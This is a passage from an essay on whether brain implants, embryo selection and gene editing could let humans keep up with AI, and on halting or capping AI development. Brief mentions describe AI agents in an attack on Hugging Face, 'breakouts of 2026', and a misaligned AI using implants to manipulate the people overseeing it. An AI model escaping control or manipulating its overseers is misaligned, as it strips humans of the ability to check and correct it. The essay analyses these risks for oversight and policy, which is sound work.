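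University researchers have built the best-known speech implants. One decoded 62 words per minute in 2023, and Moran (2026), in *Brain implants are beginning to move from science fiction into clinical trials*, writes that people now use such systems at home, at speeds approaching natural conversation. Neuralink's rival Paradromics reported a much higher rate in 2025, more than 200 bits per second, by playing tones to sheep and identifying the tones from activity in the auditory cortex. The experiment showed that the hardware can carry a lot of information, but the sheep weren't choosing what to send.

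These devices bring people with severe disabilities closer to what healthy people can already do. Neuralink's trials are all for people with medical conditions, and nobody has shown that an implant makes a healthy person more intelligent. In 2017 Musk thought people without a disability could be using the technology in about 8 to 10 years, between 2025 and 2027, depending on regulators and on how well it worked for patients.

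The closest thing to a cognitive gain from a brain implant comes from a 2018 experiment by Robert Hampson and colleagues. The participants already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, because of their epilepsy. When the researchers stimulated it with patterns based on each patient's own successful memories, scores on picture-memory tests rose by about a third. This is a real effect on thinking, but the experiment involved only a handful of patients and doesn't show that the method would help anyone understand an AI system's plans.

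### Brain interfaces without surgery

Few healthy people would accept brain surgery just to type faster, so several companies are trying to develop brain interfaces that don't require it. They have shown few results so far, although they have raised a lot of money.

Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, has raised $252 million from investors including OpenAI. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman raises $252 million for brain computer interface venture* describes it as still in an early research phase. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) promises interfaces with "much higher bandwidth" that combine biology, devices and AI, but gives no measurements. Subsense wants people to inhale magnetically controlled nanoparticles that would read and stimulate neurons. It has done some experiments on mice, but the cap it showed at Kurzweil's event was a non-working mock-up. Conduit, another start-up,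 hopes to train a model that turns thoughts into text. It has recorded thousands of hours of brain signals from people wearing headsets, which could help but isn't yet a usable interface.

Others are working with ultrasound, which can show blood flow in the brain through the skull. Bridge Neurotech raised $13.5 million for this in October 2026, according to Constantin's *‘The pieces are finally in place’* (2026). Another company, Aleph, published a detailed image of the blood vessels in a living person's brain in *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026). Aleph argues that 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001% of the brain, while thoughts are spread throughout it. Ultrasound does cover far more, but blood flow takes seconds to respond to neurons' activity, which makes it a poor fit for anyone whose main concern is speed.

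Existing devices that don't require surgery are much slower than a mouse. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* measured 0.3 to 0.5 bits per second for Brainfingers, a headband that picks up signals from the forehead, and roughly 5 to 6 for the mouse.

### Ten bits per second

Even if engineers solved all these problems and built a perfect link, people might have little to send through it. The neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that deliberate human behaviour carries only about 10 bits per second.

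Their simplest example is a fast typist who writes 120 words a minute. At five characters a word, that is 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Small differences in how hard she hits the keys don't count, because they don't change the text.

Slow fingers might explain the low rate, so Zheng and Meister also looked at people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. The solver first memorises the cube's position. There are about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible positions, or roughly 2⁶⁵, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. One champion memorised the position in about 5.5 seconds, taking in 11.8 bits per second with hardly any movement.

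| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising a string of 0s and 1s | 5 |
| Typing 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube | 12 |
| Speaking 160 words a minute | 13 |
| Memorising a pack of cards | 18 |
| Reading | 28–45 |
| Handwriting implant, 2021 | 1.5 |
| Speech implant, 2023 | about 5 |
| Neuralink cursor, 2024 | 8 |

These figures come from different tests, so small differences between them mean little. But they are all far below the roughly one billion bits per second that the eyes take in. Someone who kept up 10 bits per second for 16 waking hours would produce 576,000 bits, or 72 kilobytes, which is much less than a phone photo takes up. At 50 bits per second, the highest estimate in Zheng and Meister's survey, the day's total would be 360 kilobytes.

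If thought itself is this slow, a faster connection to a computer won't help much. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second however many electrodes he had, and suggest that he could just use a telephone. They think people overestimate the richness of their inner lives because being *able* to think any of a thousand things in the next second feels like thinking them all at once.

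Muskwiki's *Human–AI symbiosis* quotes Musk as saying in 2024 that human output averages less than one bit per second over a day. He meant this as a reason to build implants, but it seems to count against building them. A fast typist could send a day's output at that rate in under two and a half hours. If people leave their existing link idle for most of the day, its top speed can't be their main limit.

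### Is the estimate fair?

In Zimmer (2024), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objects that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate". These signals matter for designing a robotic leg, but they don't help Musk's argument much, because checking an AI system's plans is a conscious task, and Sauerbrei found the case about conscious tasks "pretty airtight".

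Matt Angle runs Paradromics, which sells implants, so he has a financial interest in the answer, but in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* he accepts that people make decisions slowly. He says implants still need to record a lot of data, just as a speed camera needs a sharp picture to read the few characters on a number plate. He also argues that rich interfaces are valuable for the experience they provide, since reading about the Grand Canyon is a poor substitute for seeing it, even if both lead to the same decisions. These are good reasons to build better implants for patients, but they don't show that implants would let people keep up with AI.

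Jiang is more open to the possibility that a faster stream of thought might exist that nobody has found a way to measure, because all the measurements come from people using ordinary bodies and tasks. But Jiang doubts that it is thousands of times faster, partly because brains evolved to control bodies that move at a certain pace. Even if software could read half-formed thoughts, the person would still have to confirm which ones she meant, since a word can become active in her brain because she is about to say it or because she has just decided not to. Jiang therefore expects large early gains, especially for patients, followed by diminishing returns.

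A simple formula shows why the same device can transform a paralysed person's life and do little for a healthy one. Let f be the share of a task that somebody spends getting information into or out of a computer, and let s be how many times faster an implant makes this part. The whole task then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/s).

If a paralysed writer spends 90% of her time picking out letters, a brain implant that makes this 1,000 times faster would make her almost ten times as productive. The same speedup would make an engineer who spends 20% of his time typing and reading, and the rest thinking, only 25% more productive.

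Most of the work of overseeing AI is thinking. During the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents left more than 70,000 messages and files on their message board. Someone who needed 30 seconds to understand each one would take about 580 hours, or more than 14 working weeks. Her decision to stop the run or let it continue would then take only one bit to communicate. An implant that delivered all the messages and files to her brain in a second would help only if it also made her understand them faster, and nobody knows how to build an implant that does this.

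### Does a person joined to an AI beat the AI alone?

Musk might reply that the AI would do the thinking, so the human mind's slowness wouldn't matter. That reply succeeds only if the person adds something to what the AI can do alone.

Chess, which Vinge used as an example of amplified intelligence, once strongly supported this hope. In 1998 Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult computers. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten him 4–0 without computers a few weeks earlier, so using a computer well was clearly a separate skill. In 2005 two amateurs with ordinary computers won a tournament that included grandmasters with computers. Human-computer teams kept their advantage for some years, but mostly lost it as the programs improved. Top correspondence players, who are allowed to use programs, now draw nearly all their games, which suggests that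 human partners add very little.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to outperform both when the person was better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment on identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. These experiments used older AI systems, but if the pattern holds, AI's progress since then makes human partners less useful.

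This can happen without the person getting any worse. Suppose she corrects half of an AI system's mistakes but spoils 2% of its right answers. If the system is right 90% of the time, then out of 100 answers she fixes 5 and spoils 1.8, so accuracy rises to 93.2%. If the system is right 99% of the time, she fixes 0.5 and spoils about 2, so accuracy falls to about 97.5%. She lowers accuracy once the system is right more than about 96% of the time.

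In 2025 Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave about 1,300 people descriptions of medical problems. Chatbots working alone identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but people who consulted the same chatbots did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people who didn't use them. Some users left out important symptoms or didn't follow good suggestions. Communication failed, as Musk would expect, but faster typing wouldn't have fixed the problem, because the users didn't know which symptoms mattered.

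A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 100,000 women went much better. The AI sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and marked suspicious areas. The radiologists had 44% fewer scans to read and found 29% more cancers than those using the usual method, and results published in 2026 showed no increase in cancers missed at screening. The trial compared the combination with doctors alone, so it didn't measure how the AI would have done by itself. But it does show that dividing the work well can matter more than a close connection between person and machine.

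Average accuracy is also the wrong measure for oversight. In the calculation above, the person made a 99% accurate system slightly worse. But if each of the system's mistakes did 1,000 times as much harm as wrongly rejecting a good answer, then for every 100 answers she would prevent as much harm as 500 wrong rejections, and cause only as much as about 2. A human partner can therefore make a system much safer even while making it less productive, provided she can recognise the disasters. The slower, safer pair may still lose business to an AI working alone, which is the pressure that Vinge and Kulveit and colleagues describe.

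### Drivers and passengers

*Wiring the Brain for AI* quotes Musk as saying in 2019 that a fast interface would give people "the option to go along for the ride". Critics of merging worry that people would go along without controlling the direction. Angle raises the same problem with robotic limbs. He says that letting an AI copilot do most of the moving is a useful stopgap, but that people want to control their own actions.

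When a person and an AI system produce something together, the person's share of the information in it can be very small. Suppose the system writes three versions of a 300-word letter and its user picks one. The letter contains about 1,500 bits of information, and her choice supplies about 1.6 of them, or 0.1%. She may still be in control, as a president is when choosing between speeches written by an aide. But the president understands the speeches and can sack the aide. Someone who picks between plans she can't understand only appears to be in control, whether she reads them on a screen or receives them through a brain implant.

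An implant could make the loss of control harder to notice. Musk wants the AI's answers to feel like the user's own thoughts, but a person can question advice more easily when she knows it came from someone else. If she experienced the AI's conclusions as her own, she would hand over her judgement without deciding to.

### A route into the brain

An implant might also give a misaligned AI system access to the people who are supposed to restrain it. Wait But Why warned in 2017 that a hacker could use a brain interface to change somebody's thoughts or vote without the victim knowing. A capable AI system could do the same, and the breakouts of 2026 showed that such systems can find software flaws that the developers had missed.

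Today's implants don't allow anything like this. Neuralink's cursor implants record from the motor cortex, and nobody knows how to write a belief or a political preference into a brain. But a device that only records could still help a manipulator. Jiang expects better implants to pick up emotion, attention and fatigue, including feelings the person hasn't reported, and an AI system could use that information to track which of its arguments were working. Devices that restore sight or touch also have to send signals into the brain, and the full merger Musk describes would require a great deal of such input.

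Developers can adjust an AI system's motives, much as the parasite *Toxoplasma* changes a rat's. A two-way brain implant could let the AI adjust a person's motives in return, and an overseer whose judgement the AI can alter cannot act as a check on it.

A deeper problem with Musk's argument is that a fast link to an AI system doesn't give it good goals. People don't need to merge with a system that has good goals to be safe from it, and merging with one that lacks them brings it closer to the people it might harm. A defender could answer that the AI in an implant would have no goals of its own and would only pursue its user's. Building such an AI would solve the alignment problem, but it would be just as valuable in a phone. Musk also wants to spread power widely, but that depends on who can use the best AI systems and hardly at all on whether they use them through an implant.

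### Copying the brain

Brain emulation would avoid the slow link by running a copy of a person's brain on a computer, where it might think much faster than the original, but it is a long way off. Scientists finished mapping the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain in 2024, and Philip Shiu and colleagues used the map to build a simulation that correctly predicted which neurons take part in feeding and grooming. The fly has about 140,000 neurons and a human about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many. A wiring map also leaves out much of how neurons behave, so researchers need recordings of living brains too. *High-speed microscopy reveals electrical activity across the brain* (Trafton, 2026) describes a new MIT microscope that can image electrical activity in neurons across an organism's entire brain, but no existing instrument can do this for every neuron in a human brain. If emulation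 ever worked, it would address the capability gap better than a faster link would, because it could speed up thought. People who stayed in their bodies would then have to trust the copies as well as the AI.

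## Embryo selection and gene editing for intelligence

Genetic enhancement could make people think better, whereas the main weakness of implants is that they only give people a faster link to a computer. Several American companies already sell a mild form of enhancement, ranking a couple's IVF embryos by predicted IQ. This would probably add only a few IQ points, far too few to match AI. Methods that might add many more don't yet work in people, and any children they produced would take about two decades to grow up.

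### How a score ranks embryos

Thousands of small differences in DNA affect intelligence, nearly all of them very slightly. At one position in the genome, for example, some people have the letter A where others have a G. Researchers look for these differences by comparing the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people with their test results. A *polygenic score* adds up the estimated effects. If each G at some position goes with an extra 0.1 IQ points, someone who inherited a G from both parents gets 0.2 points. Nucleus Genomics, one of the companies, uses about seven million such positions, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*.

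Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper* explains that clinics have been able to test embryos for single harmful mutations, and for missing or extra chromosomes, for over two decades. Laboratories also calculate a polygenic score by reading DNA from a few of an embryo's cells, but the result is much less definite. A specific mutation in one gene causes sickle cell anaemia, as Porneso (2026) notes in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*. No single gene causes a high IQ in this way, so choosing an embryo by its score can only make a high IQ more likely.

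A score's accuracy is its R², the share of the variance in IQ that it explains. A score with an R² of 100% would predict everyone's IQ exactly. One with an R² of 10% has a correlation of about 0.32 (√0.10) with IQ.

### The gain from ten embryos

The expected gain from transferring the embryo with the highest score, compared with picking one at random, is

E(n) × 15 × √R² × √0.5.

E(n) is how far the best of n random draws lies above the average, measured in standard deviations, and is 1.54 for ten draws. The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ in the population. The √0.5 accounts for siblings differing less than strangers do. About half the variance in a score comes from differences between couples, and the other half arises because each parent passes on one of two copies of each stretch of DNA at random. A couple's embryos differ only in which copies they inherit, so the standard deviation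 of their scores is about 71% of the population's.

For ten embryos and a score that explains 10% of the variance, the average gain is 1.54 × 15 × 0.316 × 0.707, or about 5.2 IQ points. Individual children would vary widely around that average. If siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.5, an embryo picked at random from the same couple would still grow into a more intelligent child than the selected embryo about 36% of the time.

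Most couples would gain less than this. *Superbabies putting the pieces together*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says a typical IVF cycle produces about five embryos, and many embryos never lead to a birth. If the best one fails, the parents have to use the next best.

Scores can also be less accurate within families. Among unrelated people, a score partly reflects advantages that run in families, such as educated parents, but those don't differ between one couple's embryos. Lin, Procopio and colleagues tested this at King's College London in *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs*. RiotIQ, a company that makes IQ tests, summarises the result as a loss of about half the scores' predictive power. The gain from selection would halve if that means half the correlation, but would fall by only 29% if it means half the variance explained.

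| Embryos | R² of 10%, correlation halved among siblings | R² of 10% | R² of 19% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten, all able to become a child | 2.6 points | 5.2 | 7.1 |
| Five, all able to become a child | 2.0 | 3.9 | 5.4 |
| Five, each with a 50% chance | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.0 |

Parents also care about traits other than IQ. In the podcast interview *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight, a rival of Nucleus, discusses why most parents don't simply choose the embryo with the highest predicted IQ. Parents who give equal weight to IQ and one unrelated trait, such as heart disease risk, gain about 29% less on each than if they selected for that trait alone.

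### Why the estimates differ

Published estimates range from 2.5 points to 11.5, mostly because their authors assumed different accuracies.

| Estimate | Interest of the people behind it | Accuracy | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, 2014 | Researchers on humanity's long-term future | Hypothetical, equivalent to an R² of 50% | 11.5 points |
| Gwern, 2016–2017 | Independent writer | Upper limit, R² of 33% | 9 |
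| Karavani and colleagues, 2019 | University researchers | Scores available then | 2.5 |
| Gusev | University geneticist and critic of the companies | Upper limit for ordinary methods | 6 |
| Herasight | Sells embryo scores | Own tests on siblings | about 7 |
| Nucleus, 2026 | Sells embryo scores | Own tests on siblings, R² of 19% | 7.2 |

In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom asked what selection might achieve once scores became much better, so their figure wasn't a forecast for parents at the time. The pseudonymous writer Gwern extended their work in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* and set a lower ceiling. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), Karavani and colleagues used the much weaker scores that existed by then. They also checked large families and found that the child with the top score for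 height usually wasn't the tallest. Sasha Gusev's estimate comes from *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, in his newsletter, The Infinitesimal.

Nucleus advertises a larger number, 14.3 points, but this is the predicted gap between the best and the worst of ten embryos. Parents who ignored the score would get an average embryo, not the worst one, so the gain is half as large. The company tested its model on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry from the UK Biobank, a large medical database. Nobody has yet tracked how children born after this kind of selection turned out.

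Herasight's score has had more outside scrutiny. The company tested it on 4,642 pairs of British siblings who had taken a 13-question reasoning test. The score kept 88% of its strength within families, far more than the scores in the King's College study. Some of the difference may be because Herasight deliberately left out data on years of schooling, which partly reflect family circumstances.

The raw results imply a gain of about 5.8 points from selecting among ten embryos, just under Gusev's ceiling. Herasight raises the estimate to about 7 by correcting for the unreliability of such a short test. I think the correction is reasonable, since genes affect a person's ability and not their luck on a particular test.

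However, outsiders can't check the main figure because the company keeps its method secret. One of the journal's three reviewers recommended rejecting the paper unless it included the details.

The score also works less well outside the population it came from. Most of the variants in a score are markers, which don't affect the brain but sit near a variant that does. The links between markers and causal variants differ between populations, and most of the data come from people of European ancestry. Herasight's score kept about 66% of its effect among African American children and 59% among East Asian American children, though the East Asian American group had only 136 children.

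A couple with ten good embryos could probably expect a gain of at most about seven IQ points today, and three is more realistic for many couples. Both gains are smaller than the average difference between two siblings, which is about 12 points, and no one expects a difference of that size to enable the smarter sibling to supervise a superintelligence.

Supporters have a better argument about whole populations. If everyone's IQ rose by five points, the share of people above 145 would nearly triple, from about 0.13% to 0.38%. Those people might do a lot of useful research on AI safety. But only about one American birth in forty follows IVF. If all the children born that way gained five points and nobody else did, the number of people above 145 would rise by only about 5%.

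### Editing many variants at once

Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* sets the far larger goal of creating many people seven standard deviations above the mean, an IQ of about 205. Roughly one person in a trillion would reach that level by chance, and only about 117 billion people have ever lived. Benson-Tilsen thinks that making AI go well will probably require solving philosophical problems that are too hard for the people alive today. The overview includes a table comparing methods, but labels every number in the table as made up.

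Editing could add genetic variants that neither parent has, which embryo selection cannot do. *How to Make Superbabies*, a 2025 LessWrong post, sets out a plan for editing many variants at once to improve traits ranging from diabetes risk to intelligence. Its pseudonymous author, GeneSmith, runs a start-up working on this kind of editing and so has an interest in its success. Supporters suggest it could add 20 to 80 IQ points.

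The most promising tool is *base editing*. The older CRISPR method cuts both strands of the DNA and relies on the cell to repair the break, which early human embryos do badly. A base editor nicks one strand and changes a single letter. In 2025 doctors used a customised base editor to treat a baby with a potentially lethal genetic disorder (The New York Times, 2026). That treatment changed some of the baby's cells, but an edit to an embryo could pass to its descendants.

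Dieter Egli's team at Columbia University tried base editing on human embryos that it didn't intend to implant. *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations* (Jerabek, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes edits to a cholesterol gene and to two neighbouring blood genes. In one set of 77 cells from 13 embryos, 61% had the intended change in both copies of the cholesterol gene, 23% in one copy and 16% in neither. Seven of nine embryos were *mosaics*, meaning their cells didn't all carry the same edits. About a third of the embryos injected with the editor as a protein reached a late stage, but none of the 19 injected with it as RNA did.

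That preprint reported no large deletions. By the time Nature published the study in September, the team had found some, though far fewer than with CRISPR. They had also found unplanned changes elsewhere in the genome. AZoLifeSciences' *Advanced Gene Editing Provides Essential Tool for Studying Early Human Embryonic Development* (2026) quotes Egli as saying that safe clinical use is currently not possible. A separate team used base editing to switch off a gene in human embryos, also for basic research (*Base editing reveals an essential role for NANOG in human embryogenesis*).

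Raising intelligence would take hundreds of edits instead of two or three. The record number of edits is higher in animals than in human embryos. In 2023 the company eGenesis reported pigs with 69 edits, bred as organ donors, but 59 of those edits removed copies of much the same viral sequence, so one set of tools could find them all. Hundreds of different targets would each need their own molecular guide. *ABE9 fused to SpRY Cas9 nickase* reports injecting four guides together into mouse embryos.

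The risk of serious damage rises quickly with the number of edits. If each edit independently had a 1% chance of causing it, 100 edits would seriously damage 63% of embryos, and 500 would damage more than 99%. Even at 0.1% per edit, 500 edits would damage 39%. GeneSmith proposes editing cells in a dish, reading their DNA, and growing embryos only from the good ones. This would deal with many editing errors and with mosaicism, but nobody yet has a reliable way to turn an edited human cell into a healthy egg or embryo.

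Gene editing for intelligence works only if it changes the variants that affect intelligence. Embryo selection can rely on markers, because siblings inherit a marker together with the variant it marks, but changing the marker itself does nothing. Suppose 100 edits are made, a quarter of them hit variants that affect intelligence, and each of those adds 0.2 IQ points. The expected gain is 5 points, about the same as from choosing among ten embryos, and the other 75 edits add only risk. *Superbabies putting the pieces together* doubts, for similar reasons, that mass editing based on polygenic scores is a good idea. Larger studies should identify more of the variants that affect intelligence. In *Embryo editing for intelligence*, Gwern calls his early analysis obsolete and points readers to a 2025 paper by Peter Visscher and colleagues on editing for common diseases.

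Many variants also affect more than one trait. Herasight found that a high score for intelligence was mostly associated with good outcomes, such as fewer symptoms of ADHD, and found no clear increase in autistic traits. This is reassuring about selection, which produces people within the normal range, but it is much weaker evidence about an IQ of 205, because the effects were measured in ordinary people and might not keep adding up so far beyond that range.

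### Selecting over generations in a dish

Repeated selection would not require gene editing. A laboratory would take stem cells from the best of a group of embryos, turn them into eggs and sperm, fertilise the eggs, and select again among the new embryos. Each generation might take months instead of decades. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that five rounds of choosing one embryo in ten could raise IQ by up to 65 points, again assuming a much better genetic score than any available now. With the 10% score in the earlier example, five rounds would add at most about 26 points.

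Even that assumes the score stays accurate, but each round reshuffles the DNA, which separates some markers from the variants they mark. Selection also uses up the variation it depends on. Cells can pick up new mutations and other faults during long periods in a dish. After five rounds, the child would have no living parents in the usual sense, only ancestors several generations back, some of which were never more than embryos.

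Scientists have made eggs from mouse stem cells and bred healthy pups from them, which is the main evidence that this could work. Doing it with human cells has proved much harder. Several companies are trying, partly because lab-made eggs would help infertile couples and give every couple more embryos to choose from.

### The law and the companies

American law doesn't stop parents from choosing an embryo by predicted IQ. Live Science (2026) lists Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus as sellers of polygenic selection, though not all of them offer scores for intelligence. Nucleus launched its service in 2025 at $5,999, according to Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby*, and the price doesn't include IVF.

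Most of the resistance comes from professional bodies. In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine said there was too little evidence of polygenic screening's safety and benefit for clinics to offer it. In September 2026 the advertising industry's self-regulator recommended that Nucleus change or drop some of its claims because the company hadn't shown it could identify which embryo would have the highest adult IQ. The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) reports that Nucleus will appeal. The regulator's finding seems right, since the top-scoring embryo would often not become the most intelligent sibling.

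Britain allows clinics to test embryos only for serious conditions that its regulator has approved. Some patients have avoided this limit by asking for their embryos' raw data and sending it to an American company. In *Embryo testing*, Ilic (2026) asks where to draw the line between giving parents information and letting them select, now that technology provides more information than is clinically useful.

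The rules on editing are stricter. Congress bars federal funding for research that creates or destroys embryos, and since 2015 it has also barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Privately funded laboratory work is legal in much of the country. Genomic Prediction, which sells embryo tests, helped fund the Columbia experiments, and three of its staff are among the authors. Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses* quotes chemist Alexis Komor, who says a "gentleman's agreement" had limited such work and fears the study will lead to enhancement. Egli disagrees, arguing that the risks can't be justified without a medical need.

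China imprisoned He Jiankui for three years after he created the first gene-edited babies, born from 2018 onwards, and has since made implanting edited embryos a crime. Companies are nonetheless interested in editing embryos again. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) describes a visit to Origin Genomics in New York, which is testing its methods on cells and says it wants to correct genes that cause disease.

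### Consent, inequality and eugenics

Children can't consent to their parents' genetic choices. Defenders reply that no child consents to any genes, and that a child chosen as an embryo would not have existed if her parents had chosen another. This is a fairly good defence of selection but a poor one of editing, because the same embryo could have developed without the edit. An edited person who suffers from a mistake can reasonably say that somebody harmed her, and she may pass the mistake on to her children. (De Araujo, in *The Ethics of Genetic Cognitive Enhancement*, also treats the two methods as raising different questions.)

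*Optimized Offspring* (D'Agostino, 2026) points out that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others can't afford. Supporters answer that prices will fall and that governments could pay, as many already do for IVF. But the scores are also less accurate for people without European ancestry, and fixing that will take much more data from other populations, which subsidies wouldn't provide. A three-point advantage is small compared with what money already buys, but an 80-point one could create the "sinister elite" that Vinge's reviewer feared.

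In *There is a word for this, and that word is ‘eugenics’*, Philip Ball (2026) describes choosing the most genetically acceptable embryo as sinister in itself. Defenders distinguish the practice from twentieth-century eugenics, in which governments sterilised people they considered unfit, because parents now choose freely. That difference is important, but Fechtel (2026) argues in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* that embryo-selection companies pressure parents to help their children compete from the start of life. The argument for racing to match AI's intelligence could add to that pressure. A government that believed human survival depended on cleverer children would have a strong motive to take the choice away from parents.

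### A child conceived in 2027

Even perfect enhancement would take decades to produce researchers. A child conceived in 2027 could start research at 21, in 2048 or 2049, at the earliest, and most scientists need several more years of training. If safe editing took until 2037 to develop, the first edited researchers would start in the late 2050s. Musk guesses that AI will exceed the sum of human intelligence by about 2031, when the child conceived in 2027 would be three.

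Researchers would also learn slowly from their mistakes. *SFF's HSEE grant round*, a guide to projects that might deserve funding, calls genetic methods the most likely to work, but says they can't help anyone already alive and are hard to improve by trial and error. An AI company can test a new model within days, but geneticists who edited an embryo would wait years for a reliable IQ test and decades to find out whether the person was healthy as an adult.

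Some supporters accept this. One founder of a gene-editing company sees only about a 10% chance that enhanced people will have time to grow up before superintelligence arrives. Genetic enhancement could still matter if superintelligence takes several more decades, or if people delay it until the enhanced children are ready, as some supporters of enhancement propose.

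## Halting or capping AI so that people can catch up

There are three ways to manage the gap between human and AI capabilities. In a *race*, people raise their own abilities while AI keeps advancing. In a *halt*, governments stop AI development to delay superintelligence until people are more capable. Under a *cap*, AI advances only as far as people can still oversee it. Timing alone makes the race look close to hopeless. A halt or a cap could work in principle, but each needs an agreement that rivals have not yet made.

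### When the gap stays bounded

Let A(t) be the ability of the best AI system at time t, and H(t) the ability of the people overseeing it, both on some common scale. The capability gap is

G(t) = A(t) − H(t).

If AI gains a points a year in the long run and people gain h, the gap grows by a − h points a year. Whenever a is larger than h, the gap eventually passes any limit, however far ahead people were at the start. It can stay bounded only if, in the long run,

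h ≥ a.

A one-off enhancement doesn't meet this condition. If a new treatment raises everyone's ability by 30 points and AI gains 10 points a year, AI will match that increase in three years.

People can cope with a larger gap if they have better tools. Let M(t) be the largest gap that the oversight methods of the day can safely handle. People can then oversee AI as long as

A(t) ≤ H(t) + M(t).

A proof checker, for example, raises M without making anyone more intelligent. Supporters of the race focus on H, although M may be much easier to raise.

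| Approach | AI ability, A | Human ability, H | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Keeps rising | Rises as fast as people can manage | Human ability that keeps pace indefinitely |
| Halt | Stays where it is | Rises during the halt | Every country able to build superintelligence stops, perhaps for decades |
| Cap | Rises only when H or M does | Can rise slowly | Someone who can measure the gap and stop a company that exceeds the limit |

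### The race against the calendar

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (2025) scores 150. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 gives a record of 174, for Anthropic's Fable 5.2. Epoch estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

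| Way of raising human ability | Earliest new researchers | Rise in Epoch's index by then, at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection, starting in 2027 | 2048 | about 300 points |
| Embryo editing, if it is safe by 2037 | Late 2050s | about 440 points |
| Brain implants | No date, since none has made a healthy person more intelligent | Unknown |

These figures are not forecasts, since a trend that has lasted two years may not last thirty. But 300 points is fifteen times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so AI progress would have to slow enormously for the children to grow up in time.

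None of these points can be compared with IQ points, because an IQ score ranks a person among other people, whereas Epoch's index ranks AI models by their benchmark results. Fable 5.2 does not have an IQ of 174, and a rise of 14 on the index isn't twice the seven IQ points that embryo selection might add. Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, goes further, arguing that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts. If he is right, A(t) and H(t) are convenient fictions, and a sensible cap would apply to particular abilities, such as breaking into computers. The timing problem would remain, because AI could still overtake people at one task after another.

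A more direct measure of the race is how much AI research AI can do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The results were uneven, at 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, when a child conceived at the start of 2027 would be less than a year old.

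Automated research could also widen AI's lead over people. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common belief that progress will compound once AI does most of the work of improving AI, so that any lead grows. The paper is discussing one country's lead over another, but the reasoning applies equally to AI's lead over people. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is sceptical of such a take-off. Even if he is right, people would still lose the race if AI kept improving at today's pace.

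AI has other advantages that enhancement wouldn't give to people. A company that trains an AI to be an excellent researcher can run thousands of copies of it the same day, while every enhanced child needs her own upbringing and education. Faster chips make an AI system think faster. A company can also replace all its copies overnight with a better version, but someone born from an edited embryo can't replace her genome when editing methods improve.

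These advantages suggest that parity would be brief even if people reached it. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) cites the board game Go, where within about a year AI went from never winning a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one to the best.

AI will probably speed up biology as well and so bring better methods of enhancement, as a supporter of the race could argue, but enhanced children will still have to grow up. A treatment that made adults much more intelligent, which nobody has, would change this calculation more than any advance in embryo editing.

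### Yudkowsky and Soares's halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the first step is for every country to stop trying to build superintelligence. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was studying AI alignment long before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, whoever built it.

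They also suggest using the time to make some people more intelligent, so that those people can work out how to align a superintelligence before anyone builds one, rather than compete with AI. Today's researchers often can't tell a sound alignment plan from one that only looks sound, and if a plan failed its first real test on a superintelligence, there might be no chance to try another. Much more intelligent people might notice the flaws in a plan before it was tested.

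Designing a safe AI system requires much less than matching it at everything it will later do, just as an engineer can design a sound bridge without being as strong as the bridge. But nobody knows how much more intelligent the designers would have to be, or whether intelligence is what today's researchers lack. They might just need another thirty years, in which case a halt would help them even if nobody's intelligence were enhanced.

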